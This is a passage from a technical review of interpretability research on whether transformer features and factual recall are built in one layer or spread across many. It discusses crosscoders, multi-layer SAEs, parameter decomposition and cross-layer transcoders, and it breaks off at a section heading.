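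The team thinks this loses little for athletes, because the lookup depends almost entirely on the name. But they based the advice on one narrow task and expect that multi-hop questions may work differently. Early layers also do more than this lookup. When the team compared a token's residual stream in its full context with its residual stream after only a few preceding words, the two were similar but not identical, even at layer 0.

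In hindsight, the researchers did not find their failure surprising. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball does not help a model work out that George Brett plays baseball, so the network has to store each fact separately. There are many ways to fit a table of facts into the weights, and nothing in training favors a readable one. The only meaningful things to find partway through the lookup would be the original tokens and a noisy version of the answer.

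If that is right, the number of layers is not the only obstacle. The team also trained small networks of one or two MLP layers to memorize random labels for pairs of integers, and found them no easier to interpret. They did not publish the detailed results, which were all negative. So even an MLP that does a whole lookup by itself can be impossible to interpret.

In a later review of the project, Nanda called the results fairly negative and preferred other approaches, such as transcoders. Nanda still thought the circuit analysis was good and considered it among the most trustworthy studies of factual recall. But few researchers had built on it.

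### Building one MLP that stores the facts

A network can look up facts in a single MLP layer instead of spreading the lookup over several. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) choose the weights of one MLP so that it stores any given set of facts. They use a gated MLP, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the input after passing at least one of them through a function such as ReLU. Many current language models use gated MLPs.

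Their simplest construction is close to the athlete task. Suppose that a name is a vector x with 1 in the position of the first name, −1 in the position of the surname and 0 elsewhere. Let t(p, q) be the number to store for the name "p q". The MLP has one neuron for each token p and computes

output = Σ ReLU(x_p) × (Ax)_p, summed over all tokens p

where the matrix A has zeros on its diagonal and −t(p, q) everywhere else. For Michael Jordan, ReLU(x_p) is 1 for the Michael neuron and 0 for all others. The Michael neuron's second factor is

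A[Michael, Michael] − A[Michael, Jordan] = 0 + t(Michael, Jordan)

so the output is exactly the stored number. Michael Duncan has a separate entry, t(Michael, Duncan), so the MLP avoids the false matches that a single ReLU neuron would produce.

Every neuron in this MLP is easy to interpret, since it holds the table entries for one first name. But the table has an entry for every pair of tokens, including pairs that are nobody's name. Dugan and colleagues therefore give a general version that works for almost any set of inputs. It stores a short code for each answer, which a linear step expands into the full output vector. For well-separated output vectors, the number of parameters grows as F log V, where F is the number of facts and V the number of possible answers. This is the best possible rate. The sports of 1,500 athletes amount to about 1,500 × log₂ 3 ≈ 2,400 bits, whereas a block of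 Pythia 2.8B has tens of millions of weights. These facts alone would not need five MLPs, but the same layers have to store much else too.

The constructed MLPs also worked inside one-layer transformers that had to find a key token among irrelevant ones and output its value. The researchers could give a transformer a different set of facts by replacing its whole MLP, without retraining. But Dugan, Garcia and colleagues explain in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* that they had to remove the residual connections and freeze some of the attention weights so that the facts would pass through the MLP. Residual connections let several layers of a normal model contribute to the same sum, so the experiment shows that one MLP can store the facts, but not that training would put them in one MLP.

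A follow-up shows why a network might use more neurons for a fact than it strictly needs. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, study the margin, the amount by which the right answer's score exceeds that of the closest wrong one. Attention passes the MLP a slightly noisy version of the key, and a fact stored with a tiny margin is lost in the noise. For a simple construction with random embeddings, they show that the smallest margin is at least

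1 − C √(F log F / (m·d))

where m is the number of neurons, d is the width of the residual stream and C is a constant. More neurons therefore make every fact more robust. In this construction it makes no difference whether the m neurons sit in one MLP or in five that all read the same input, since their outputs simply add up. This fits Cunningham's suggestion that spreading may be common because it has no disadvantage. However, the MLPs in Pythia did not all work from the same input, so the formula does not describe them directly.

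### Later attempts on trained models

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) split the weights of GPT-2 small into simple components and kept those needed for two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. It found two components in the first MLP that were active only for parts of Bryant's name and one that was active only for "Woods". Suppressing these components in the original model made the correct sport much less likely, but the model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

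Christensen and Smith suggest that the network may store these facts in the first MLP. But they used only two sentences, both with distinctive names. They point out that "Kobe" alone is strongly associated with basketball, so the model may not need to combine tokens to find the sport. In Pythia, too, the probe could identify some athletes' sports before MLP 2. The result does not show where a model stores facts about people with common names.

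The broadest test so far supports the view that recall is spread over several layers. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied 2,000 facts in each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they searched for a path, a set of layers that must process the name for the model to answer "German". The other layers received activations from a prompt about someone with a different mother tongue, such as Bill Gates. The average path, counting the embedding as a step, had 5.9 steps in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen.

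The paths skipped at least one layer in 79% of cases in Qwen but only 33% in LLaMA, so most facts in LLaMA needed every layer up to the point where the answer was ready. The search also found an alternative path in more than 80% of cases in both models, usually longer and ending in deeper layers. Hochman and colleagues do not know whether the models use these alternatives in normal operation or only when an intervention blocks the usual path.

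These experiments cannot show how the layers divide the computation, because each step in a path is a whole block, including attention, and the test is whether the model gives the right answer. A layer counts as necessary whether it computes a feature that the next layer needs or only raises the score of "German" enough to beat the other answers.

A researcher who follows the advice to study only the finished embedding can miss part of the computation. In another experiment, Hochman and colleagues passed the name's representation at the end of the path to all higher layers and gave the lower layers activations from the other person's prompt. LLaMA then gave the right answer in only about 56% of cases, and Qwen in 44%. In the other cases, the model also needed information from earlier layers' versions of the name, which attention can copy to later tokens before the lookup is complete.

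## Do features belong to one layer or to many?

Hochman and colleagues identified the layers that recall of a fact depends on, but not the features in those layers. Researchers train sparse dictionaries on several layers at once to follow individual features through a network. An SAE trained only on layer 12 can't show whether a feature belongs to layer 12, because it provides no features from other layers for comparison.

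### One dictionary for all layers

Lindsey and colleagues, who described neighbouring layers as almost parallel branches, call such a dictionary a crosscoder. Let a_l be the activation vector at layer l for one token. The crosscoder computes a single list of feature activations from all the layers,

f = ReLU(Σ E_l a_l + b), summed over all layers l

and rebuilds every layer from that list:

â_l = D_l f + c_l

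The matrices E_l and D_l are the encoder and decoder for layer l, and b and c_l are learned constants. Each feature has one activation per token but a separate decoder vector at every layer. The length of that vector, its decoder norm, indicates how strongly the feature appears there. Training minimizes

loss = Σ |a_l − â_l|² + Σ f_i |D_{l,i}|

where the first sum runs over layers, the second over layers and features, and D_{l,i} is the decoder vector of feature i at layer l.

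The second term keeps few features active, and its form affects how far features spread across layers. A feature with a decoder vector of length 1 at each of four layers adds 4 to the penalty per unit of activation, as much as four separate SAE features would. If the penalty instead used the length of the four vectors joined into one, the feature would add only √4 = 2, and training would favor spreading features out. Summing the lengths does not favor spreading, but merging still helps the crosscoder because one dictionary entry can replace four.

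Merging can make a computation look much simpler. Lindsey and colleagues imagine two features that are present from some layer L onwards. The MLPs in layers L + 2 and L + 3 combine them into a third, and all three are still in the residual stream at layer L + 4. Separate SAEs for each layer would find 13 features, since the first two would each appear five times and the third three times, whereas an ideal crosscoder would find only three features.

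To test this, the team compared a crosscoder trained on the residual stream at every layer of an 18-layer model with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss. If every feature existed at only one layer, the crosscoder would have had no advantage, so the result shows that many features recur across layers. But a feature can recur without being built up over several layers, because a vector written once into the residual stream stays there until something cancels it. At large budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much training computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

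The researchers also confined each feature to a window of K adjacent layers. The loss changed fairly steadily between K = 1 and K = 18, which suggests that no single span is typical. If most features spanned about five layers, widening the window should have stopped helping at around K = 5.

### Features that grow and drift

Lindsey and colleagues plotted the decoder norms of 50 randomly chosen features across the 18 layers. Most features' norms peaked at one layer and were lower on either side. Some fell abruptly, but many fell gradually, and many features had a substantial norm at most or all layers.

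Gradual growth is what we would expect if several layers built a feature together. It is also what we would expect if one layer finished the feature and later layers made it stronger, as the team acknowledges. Suppose that the norm is 1/3 after layer 5, 2/3 after layer 6 and 1 after layer 7:

| | Joint construction | Later amplification |
|---|---|---|
| What MLP 5 does | Computes a third of the feature | Computes the whole feature, with a small vector |
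| What MLPs 6 and 7 do | Each compute another third from the original inputs | Read what MLP 5 wrote and add more of it |
| Probe after layer 5 | May confuse the feature with others | Already succeeds |
| MLPs 6 and 7 if MLP 5's output is missing | Still write their thirds | Stop writing |

The decoder norms are identical in both columns. A crosscoder alone can't distinguish the cases, because it computes the feature's activation from all the layers at once. On a token where layer 5 is ambiguous, it can detect the feature from layer 7 and still assign it a vector at layer 5. Distinguishing the cases requires intervening on the model, as in the last row.

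The fading after the peak may have a simpler cause than later layers erasing the feature. The residual stream's norm usually grows with depth, and the researchers rescaled the activations so that each layer contributed about equally to training. A feature that no later layer changes would therefore shrink relative to the stream. If the stream's norm doubled, the feature's rescaled norm would halve.

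The directions of the decoder vectors are harder to explain by passive transport, because a vector that stayed in the stream would keep its direction. Most features' directions were far more stable than expected by chance, but they still drifted substantially, even across layers where the feature was strong.

To see what one MLP does to features, the team trained another crosscoder to read the stream entering an MLP and reconstruct both that stream and the MLP's output. They then measured how much of each feature's total decoder norm lay on the output side. By this measure, the features fell into three distinct groups: those only in the input, those shared by input and output, and those only in the output, which the MLP had newly computed. The new features often seemed more abstract than the features that fed them. For example, one responded to words that express uniqueness, such as "special"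 and "exceptional", while each of its strongest input features responded to one such word in particular contexts.

The shared features may explain the drift. Their input and output directions were positively related on average, but only weakly and with wide variation. The MLP therefore seems to pass on many features without changing them nonlinearly, but to write them in a different direction.

The new features are the best sign in these experiments that a single MLP computes something recognizable. The shared group, however, probably mixes features that the MLP only passes on with features that it helps build. If several layers build a feature together, an MLP in the middle would receive part of the feature in its input and add more of it in its output, so the crosscoder would classify the feature as shared. All these results come from a preliminary research note, which did not systematically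 test how interpretable the features were.

### One token and many tokens

A crosscoder feature can have a different direction at each layer, but its relative strength across layers is the same for every token, because the decoder norms are fixed after training. A crosscoder therefore can't show whether a feature appears at layer 6 for one token and layer 14 for another. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained a single ordinary SAE on the residual streams of all layers, treating each layer's vector as a separate training example. Each of its features has the same direction at every layer, but its activation can differ from layer to layer.

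The team expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on, since the residual stream preserves information. Most features were active at many layers when counted across 10 million tokens, but for a single token, a feature was often active at only one layer.

To measure this, the team treated each feature's activations as a distribution over layers. If h_l is the feature's activation at layer l for one token, then

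share of layer l = h_l / Σ h_m, summed over all layers m

If a feature is active only at layer 3 for one token and only at layer 9 for another, the variance of its active layer is zero for each token. If the two tokens count equally, the pooled variance is 9, because each layer is 3 away from the average of 6. In the trained dictionaries, a feature's variance for a single token was only about 1 to 10% of its variance over all tokens. That pooled variance was 54 to 88% of the variance over all features and tokens, and this share tended to be larger in larger models.

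At face value, the same feature appears at different layers for different pieces of text, so a researcher who tried to assign it to one MLP would have to choose different MLPs for different tokens. The same pattern could explain why Gurnee and Tegmark's latitude probes improve smoothly across layers.

The finding is surprising because a feature active at only one layer must vanish from the stream immediately afterwards, and the corrections Patrawala and colleagues measured between neighbouring layers are too weak to remove most features. Drift is a more likely explanation. If a feature rotates from one layer to the next, the SAE's fixed direction for it no longer matches, and the SAE may assign it to another dictionary entry. Lawson and colleagues concluded that drift is a serious obstacle to finding meaningful variables with SAEs. Their SAE also kept only the 32 largest activations for each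 vector, so a feature that was still present could be dropped when others became stronger.

The researchers tried to remove the drift by first applying Belrose and colleagues' tuned-lens translators. Features then spread over somewhat more layers for a single token, but the overall picture stayed the same. The translators were trained to recover next-token predictions, so they may not line up features that have little to do with those predictions.

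### Where crosscoders read their features

Decoder norms show where a crosscoder writes a feature, but not which layers it uses to detect the feature. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured the second property. For each layer l, they put zeros in place of that layer's activations in the crosscoder's input and recorded the average relative change in the feature's activation:

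S_l = average of |z − z_without_l| / z

Here z is the feature's normal activation. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) They defined functional coherence as

functional coherence = Σ S_l / max S_l

Functional coherence is 1 if the feature depends on one layer and L if it depends equally on all L layers. For example, if removing layer 5 changes the activation by 80%, removing either layer 4 or layer 6 alone changes it by 40%, and the other layers have no effect, the functional coherence is (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4)/0.8 = 2. The team also calculated norm coherence, which is the same ratio with decoder norms in place of S_l.

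In one study, crosscoders were trained on eight places in the middle of GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Gemma-2-2B. In Pythia-410M, average norm coherence was above 7 out of a possible 8, but average functional coherence was only about 2. Features that looked evenly spread by norm therefore depended on very few layers.

Demou and colleagues blame the design of the crosscoder. Its encoder has separate weights for every layer, with nothing to tie a feature's weights at layer 5 to its weights at layer 6. Nor does the loss discourage a feature from relying on a single layer. Their alternative, the fmxcoder, makes two changes. It builds every encoder weight from three small matrices,

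weight(j, i, l) = trace(A_j B_i C_l)

where j is the position in the activation vector, i the feature and l the layer. (The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.) All features share the matrices C_l, so they draw on a common set of patterns across layers. The decoder has the same structure. In the second change, the researchers set each layer's input to zero with a probability of 5% during training, while the dictionary still had to rebuild all the layers. A feature that reads from only one layer fails whenever that layer is missing.

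They tested how well individual features detected categories such as a news topic or a programming language. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, averaged over six such tasks. F1 is high only if a feature finds most examples of a category and raises few false alarms.

| Model | SAEs | Crosscoder | Factorized | Factorized and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
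| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The new dictionaries also cut the reconstruction error of the standard crosscoder by 25 to 50%. A language model judged whether the words that activated each feature shared a meaning. Of the 16,384 features in each dictionary, it found a shared meaning for 128 to 405 in the standard crosscoders and 1,195 to 3,319 in the masked fmxcoders. In the Gemma fmxcoder, a feature for US states and cities had a functional coherence of 6.9, while a digit detector had 1.0.

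These results show that the standard crosscoder is a poor tool for finding a model's features. It has as many features as the fmxcoder and unrestricted weights, so it could have represented anything the fmxcoder learned, but training did not find that solution. Its low functional coherence is therefore weak evidence that the model's features are local.

But the redesigned dictionary doesn't show that features span many layers either. Factorization alone gave the best scores in all four models and did not raise functional coherence. Coherence doubled only when the team added masking, which penalizes features for relying on one layer, and masking lowered the scores. The extra spread across layers is partly a result of that penalty.

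Functional coherence also describes the dictionary's encoder rather than the model's computation. For example, a token's embedding shows whether it is a digit, and that information may well remain in the stream for many layers, but a crosscoder needs to read it from only one of them. A feature that persists could therefore have both a large decoder norm everywhere and a functional coherence of 1. The study covers only eight locations per model and one training run per variant, and the researchers acknowledge that their language-model judge was not always reliable.

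### Features of the activations and features of the model

Low reconstruction error at one or many layers doesn't guarantee that a dictionary has found the features the model uses. In 2025 some interpretability researchers argued that explaining a layer's activations in isolation is likely to reveal features of the activations (patterns that summarize the data at that layer) instead of features of the model (those that its later computations depend on).

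The features an SAE finds in a model's activations can differ from the features the model uses, because activations inherit patterns from the data. Suppose a model receives two numbers, x and y, that always lie on a complicated curve in its training data, but the model treats them as independent. An SAE could discover the curve even though the model doesn't use it.

A dictionary can also capture the right information but divide it into the wrong features. For example, a layer might represent red and blue squares and circles, with later layers reading colour and shape separately. An SAE can represent these with four features such as "red square", one active at a time, or with "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", two active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the first set, even though the model uses the second.

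The argument applies most directly to MLP neurons. Suppose that ten ReLU neurons approximate x², and that the output weights use only the one combination of neurons that gives x². The activations can also vary in nine orthogonal directions, which have no effect on later layers. An SAE trained on the ten neurons doesn't use the output weights, so nothing in its training favors the useful direction. In a real layer with thousands of such groups of overlapping neurons, SAE features along the unused directions might each respond to a recognizable kind of input and look interpretable.

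Shi and colleagues describe a case of this kind in a trained model. An ordinary SAE used 593 features around one direction along which the activations varied a lot. Another SAE, trained to preserve the model's output as well as its later activations, used two. When the researchers replaced the activations along that direction with values from other inputs, after the first token, the output hardly changed, so the ordinary SAE had used hundreds of features on variation that mattered little to the model.

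Readers of the 2025 argument agreed with many of its examples but thought it proved less than its proponents suggested. One reply was that researchers can test each feature by changing it and watching the output. The proponents answered that such a test may show that a feature matters without showing whether the model uses that feature or another that points in a similar direction.

Another reply was that, in the coloured-shapes example, "red square" and "red circle" together cover everything red, so a researcher could add up their effects to recover the effect of "red". A dictionary that divides concepts differently from the model might still tell people what the model represents. The proponents objected that the same defence would justify staying with neurons, since every feature is some combination of neurons. The reader answered that a dictionary adds human-readable meanings, which neurons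 lack.

Sparsity also doesn't always favour combined features. If three colours and three shapes are active at once, a dictionary of pairs needs 3 × 3 = 9 active features, while separate dictionaries need 3 + 3 = 6. The proponents accepted this but pointed out that the sparser description still might not be the one the model uses.

One commenter argued that if an MLP only rotates the curve in the first example, a crosscoder trained on activations from before and after the MLP would find the same false features on both sides, since rotation preserves the curve's shape. The proponents agreed that standard crosscoders and transcoders share many of the problems of SAEs. So finding a feature at ten layers doesn't prove that the model uses it at any of them. A dictionary needs information about what later layers use, which might come from those layers' weights or from the effect on the output.

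### Half-built features in autoencoder errors

An SAE rebuilds activations imperfectly, and the part it misses can be important. Shi and colleagues describe circuits for subject-verb agreement made of SAE features. When researchers removed the SAE errors from the residual stream, the model's performance collapsed. If layers build features jointly, these errors may contain partly built features. For example, an SAE trained at layer 14 might miss a partial "plural subject" feature that another SAE captures in full at layer 18.

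Researchers tested this idea on Gemma-2 2B, a 26-layer model, with sentence openings such as "The girls that the assistants hate", which need a plural verb next. At the last word, they replaced the SAE errors in all but the last two layers with their averages. The remaining circuit reproduced only 13% of the model's preference for the right verb. With the errors still averaged, they then restored some SAE features to their normal values. If the errors mattered only as early stages of the plural-subject feature, restoring that feature at layer 18 should have brought back the preference for the right verb.

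It had no effect. Restoring 25 features at layer 18 raised the figure to about 60%, and restoring 25 at each of layers 18 and 19 raised it to roughly 80%. Restoring as few as three features per layer from layers 16 to 21 fully repaired the damage. The errors therefore seem to act largely through a small set of later features, not a single one.

This pattern fits half-built features, but it also fits complete features that the SAEs failed to capture and that later layers used as inputs. In both cases, restoring the later features would make the errors unnecessary. The researchers doubted that SAEs at about a dozen successive layers would all miss the same complete feature in so common a task. But those SAEs were trained similarly, so they could all miss the same features. A crosscoder might have distinguished the two explanations by showing whether the restored features were already growing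 in the layers where the errors mattered. The team tried to train one, but many of its features never became active.

The errors could also hold rare combinations of finished features, such as "A or B but not both", that an SAE lacks the capacity to represent. In an early test, probes seemed to detect many properties more accurately from the errors than from the full residual stream, but this advantage disappeared with a better method of training the probes.

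### Components made of weights

Parameter decomposition looks for mechanisms in the weights, so it need not assign a feature to any layer. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* writes all the weights of a network, θ, as a sum:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each component P_c has an entry for every weight in the network, so a component that stores the fact that the sky is blue could include small changes to neurons in several layers. The components are trained so that they add up to the original weights, as few as possible are needed for any one input, and each one is simple.

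Simplicity here means low rank. A rank-one matrix reads one direction and writes one direction. The method adds up the ranks of a component's matrices over all layers, so it penalises a component more for spanning more layers. Even so, it found components that used neurons in both MLPs of the small network that splits 100 functions between two layers. It made more mistakes there than in the one-layer version, and more components represented two functions at once.

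Each component is as large as the network itself, which makes the method impractical for big models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* therefore uses rank-one pieces that each lie within one weight matrix. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes such a piece in terms of features. If the piece is the matrix u vᵀ and x is the input to the weight matrix, the piece adds

g · (v · x) · u

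to the output. The vector v sets what the piece reads and u sets what it writes, while g is a number that depends on the input and sets whether the piece takes part. A mechanism that spans layers is then a group of pieces, which the researchers have to assemble.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) applied this approach to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The method split the model's 24 weight matrices, excluding the embeddings, into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 remained in use, and each token needed 205 on average. A small network learned to predict an importance g between 0 and 1 for every piece on every token. The method then scaled every piece by some factor between its g and 1, and the model's output was supposed to stay the same whatever the factors were.

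The requirement works well for layers that cancel each other, such as the earlier pair that write +0.4 and −0.4 for an absent feature. Both layers would seem unimportant under a looser test, because removing them together changes nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues would count both as necessary, because removing only one leaves an error of 0.4. Their method also partly avoids the activation-space problem, because it keeps a piece only if the output depends on it.

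In practice, the decomposed model met the requirement only partly. With random factors, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after 27% of its training. When the researchers searched for the most damaging factors, the output stayed roughly sensible after 20 search steps but collapsed after 160. The pieces needed fewer active parts than transcoders to reconstruct the model, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained and tested the methods on the same objectives.

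The experiment gives little evidence so far about whether mechanisms cross layers. Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a way to cluster pieces from different matrices into larger components, but they rarely used it because most pieces made sense alone. Clustering pieces from successive MLPs would also not show whether the MLPs built a feature together or the later ones amplified it, since the pieces would be active on the same tokens in both cases. A four-layer model has few layers over which to spread a feature, so a deeper network would give a stronger test. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) makes such a test more practical by recovering only the mechanisms that a model uses on a chosen set of inputs.

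## Circuits in which features may skip layers

With one ordinary transcoder per layer, every feature belongs to a single MLP, so a signal that five MLPs strengthen in turn appears as a chain of five features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) uses one feature to represent the whole chain. The resulting circuits are much shorter, but it is hard to tell how much of the shortening reflects the model's own computation.

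### Reading at one layer and writing to many

Their tool is the cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. Let x_l be the residual stream entering the MLP at layer l, and y_l the MLP's output. The CLT computes

a_l = JumpReLU(E_l x_l)

ŷ_l = Σ D_{k→l} a_k, summed over all layers k ≤ l

The encoder E_l reads only the stream at layer l. JumpReLU sets a number to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. The matrix D_{k→l} contains the vectors that the features of layer k add to the predicted output of MLP l. A feature that reads at layer 3 can therefore help predict the outputs of MLP 3 and later MLPs, but not earlier ones. A crosscoder reads from all layers, so its features have no such layer order.

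Training minimizes

loss = Σ |y_l − ŷ_l|² + λ Σ tanh(c · |D_i| · a_i)

The first sum runs over layers and the second over features. |D_i| is the length of the vector formed by joining all of feature i's output vectors, and λ and c are constants. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds about 1 to the sum whether it writes to one layer or to ten.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model with the CLT's predictions and left attention unchanged, the top prediction matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average text, because the team kept only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Errors also build up from layer to layer, since each layer receives a slightly wrong stream and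 the CLT was not trained on such inputs.

### An exact match on one prompt

To study a single prompt, the team fixes the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values in the original model. They also add an error term, y_l − ŷ_l, at every layer and token to correct the CLT's output. The resulting local replacement model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

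With attention fixed, the only nonlinear steps left are the features' thresholds. For two features s and t at the same token, the direct influence of s on t is

edge = a_s × Σ d_{s,l} · e_t, summed over layers l from that of s to the one below t

where d_{s,l} is the vector that s writes at layer l, and e_t is the vector that t reads with. Suppose that s reads at layer 3 with an activation of 2, that t reads at layer 6, and that the dot products for layers 3, 4 and 5 are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The edge is then 2 × 1 = 2. Influence that travels through attention adds terms of the same kind. The features, the error terms and these edges form an attribution graph, which the team prunes to the parts that matter most for the output.

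Paths in this graph include the steps in the MLPs but not the steps a model takes to decide where to attend. On a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", Haiku's graph runs directly from the first "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". It leaves out how the attention head found that position, a step that took a separate layer in the small transformer of the first section. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the letter B to features that are active after "(B)" but does not show how the model recognized 1945 as the right year. A short path can therefore understate the depth of a computation for reasons unrelated to the CLT.

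### Seven steps in one layer

Ameisen and colleagues compared the CLT with per-layer transcoders on the 18-layer model, using ten million features for each. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose correct completion is "Denmark", the per-layer graph had a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features. In the CLT's graph, these were all combined into features at layer 1. The table gives scores for two individual prompts.

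| Measure | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length (analogy about capitals) | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness (prompt that continues with "telephone") | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement (same prompt) | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Completeness is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens instead of error terms, averaged over the nodes that matter for the output. Replacement is the share of influence on the output that travels from the input tokens through features alone. Switching to the cross-layer version also gave the biggest improvement on a larger set of prompts.

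Shorter paths alone could account for most of the gap in replacement score. If about 80% of the input at every step comes from features, a path of 2.3 steps keeps 0.8^2.3 ≈ 0.60 of the influence, while a path of 3.7 steps at 78% keeps 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40. Both results are close to the measured scores, although the path lengths come from a different prompt. A dictionary can therefore score higher by shortening paths, whether or not the model's own computation is short.

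*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on GPT-2 and found that CLTs were generally better than per-layer transcoders with about the same number of parameters, though not dramatically better. It lists as an open question what the cross-layer connections correspond to in the model. If they only carried forward a linear part of each MLP, a per-layer transcoder with an added linear path should do as well as a CLT. On GPT-2, adding this path lowered the reconstruction error but generally did not raise the replacement score.

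### Why a short path does not settle the depth

There is good reason to believe the shorter Copenhagen path. The residual stream grows with depth, so a feature that one layer writes once fades relative to the rest, and later layers have to amplify it to keep it readable. If the seven steps are this kind of amplification, they contain only one level of the hierarchy, and counting seven levels would overestimate its depth.

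But in the same per-layer graph, Ameisen and colleagues also describe Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features alternately strengthen each other. The CLT's graph shows none of this. They acknowledge that if the original model works this way, the CLT is unfaithful to it.

The same doubt applies to the graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Among its several features for the name is a layer 1 feature that already responds to the pair "Michael Jordan". In Pythia, Google DeepMind found that recall depended on connections between successive MLPs. The models differ, so the two results need not conflict, but a layer 1 feature that can write to every later MLP would hide such connections if they existed.

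Some computations still take several layers of features in a CLT. For 36 + 59, Haiku's graph has features for the two numbers, then features for combinations such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", then features for the sum. A feature that reads two digits directly and is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it cannot detect only sums of 5. A single neuron could not recognize basketball players from the tokens of their names for the same reason. The interventions partly agreed with the graph. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features made Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. Suppressing the "ends in 9" features made it answer 91, although adding 6 to 6 in the last digit would give 92.

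Broader tests also gave mixed results. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the real model. The same perturbation applied to the local replacement model and the original model produced changes with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but these changes diverged considerably over further layers. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities, so neither tool is clearly more faithful by this test.

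### A two-step computation reported as one

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that training pushes CLTs towards circuits that are too short. Its main example is a network with weights that the researchers set by hand. The network has two MLP layers, and its four inputs a, b, c and d are each 1 or −1. It computes whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

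e = ReLU(a − b − 1),  f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1),  h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

This is 1 only if both pairs differ. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition, and the circuit has two steps.

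The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly using eight first-layer features as a lookup table, and its second-layer features were never active. Four of the eight each recognized one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and wrote both the first layer's output and the final answer. The other four detected pairs that were equal. Per-layer transcoders reconstructed the network equally well, and the one for the second layer read only e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does.

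The sparsity penalty is the reason. For the input a = c = 1 and b = d = −1, e, g and i are all 1. Suppose one first-layer feature writes e and g, a vector of length √2, and a second-layer feature writes i, a vector of length 1. If the penalty is length times activation, the total for these two features is √2 + 1 ≈ 2.4. A single feature that writes all three has a penalty of only √3 ≈ 1.7, because the penalty uses the length of the joined vector. With tanh, which roughly counts strongly active features, the penalties are about 2 and 1. Skipping the middle step gives a lower penalty in both cases, and the reconstruction is just as good.

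When the work first appeared online, one commenter asked for inputs on which the CLT and the network disagree, because they cared about an unfaithful circuit only if it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Such inputs are easy to find for a lookup table of this kind. Suppose one of its four "yes" features is ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) and the other three differ only in the signs of a, b, c and d. Together, the four features match i on all 16 training inputs. But for a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, the network computes e = 2 and therefore i = 1, while all four features give 0. The researchers welcomed the test but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement than matching outputs, because two different methods of multiplication can agree on every input.

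Another commenter pointed out that one MLP could do the whole task, and wondered whether it mattered that the CLT used one step. The researchers replied that a CLT is meant to show how this network solved the task, and this network used two steps. The commenter also thought that the paper's example from a real model might show only that one CLT had missed one feature.

In that example, Gemma-2-2B has memorized the text of a common software license and continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". Per-layer transcoders found features in late layers that are active on lists of present-tense verbs and help produce "sell". These features were active on 11 of 20 new texts with such lists and on none of 20 control texts. Suppressing them made the model write "selling" in the real license and shifted its predictions to forms such as "publishing" and "printing" in an invented one.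 The researchers found no counterpart in the CLT, whose graph connected "sell" mainly to features in layers 0 and 1, as if the model had simply memorized the phrase. They caution that the CLT's graph could be correct and the extra structure could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

Two broader measurements also suggest that the CLT may skip steps. In GPT-2 small, the CLT often had more than three times as many active features in layer 0 as in later layers, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in all layers. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the CLT's contributions to the top prediction came from layers 0 and 1. However, an accurate CLT would show the same pattern if the model computed most features early and then only amplified them, so these measurements don't prove that the CLT skips steps.

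### Why per-layer circuits are not the truth either

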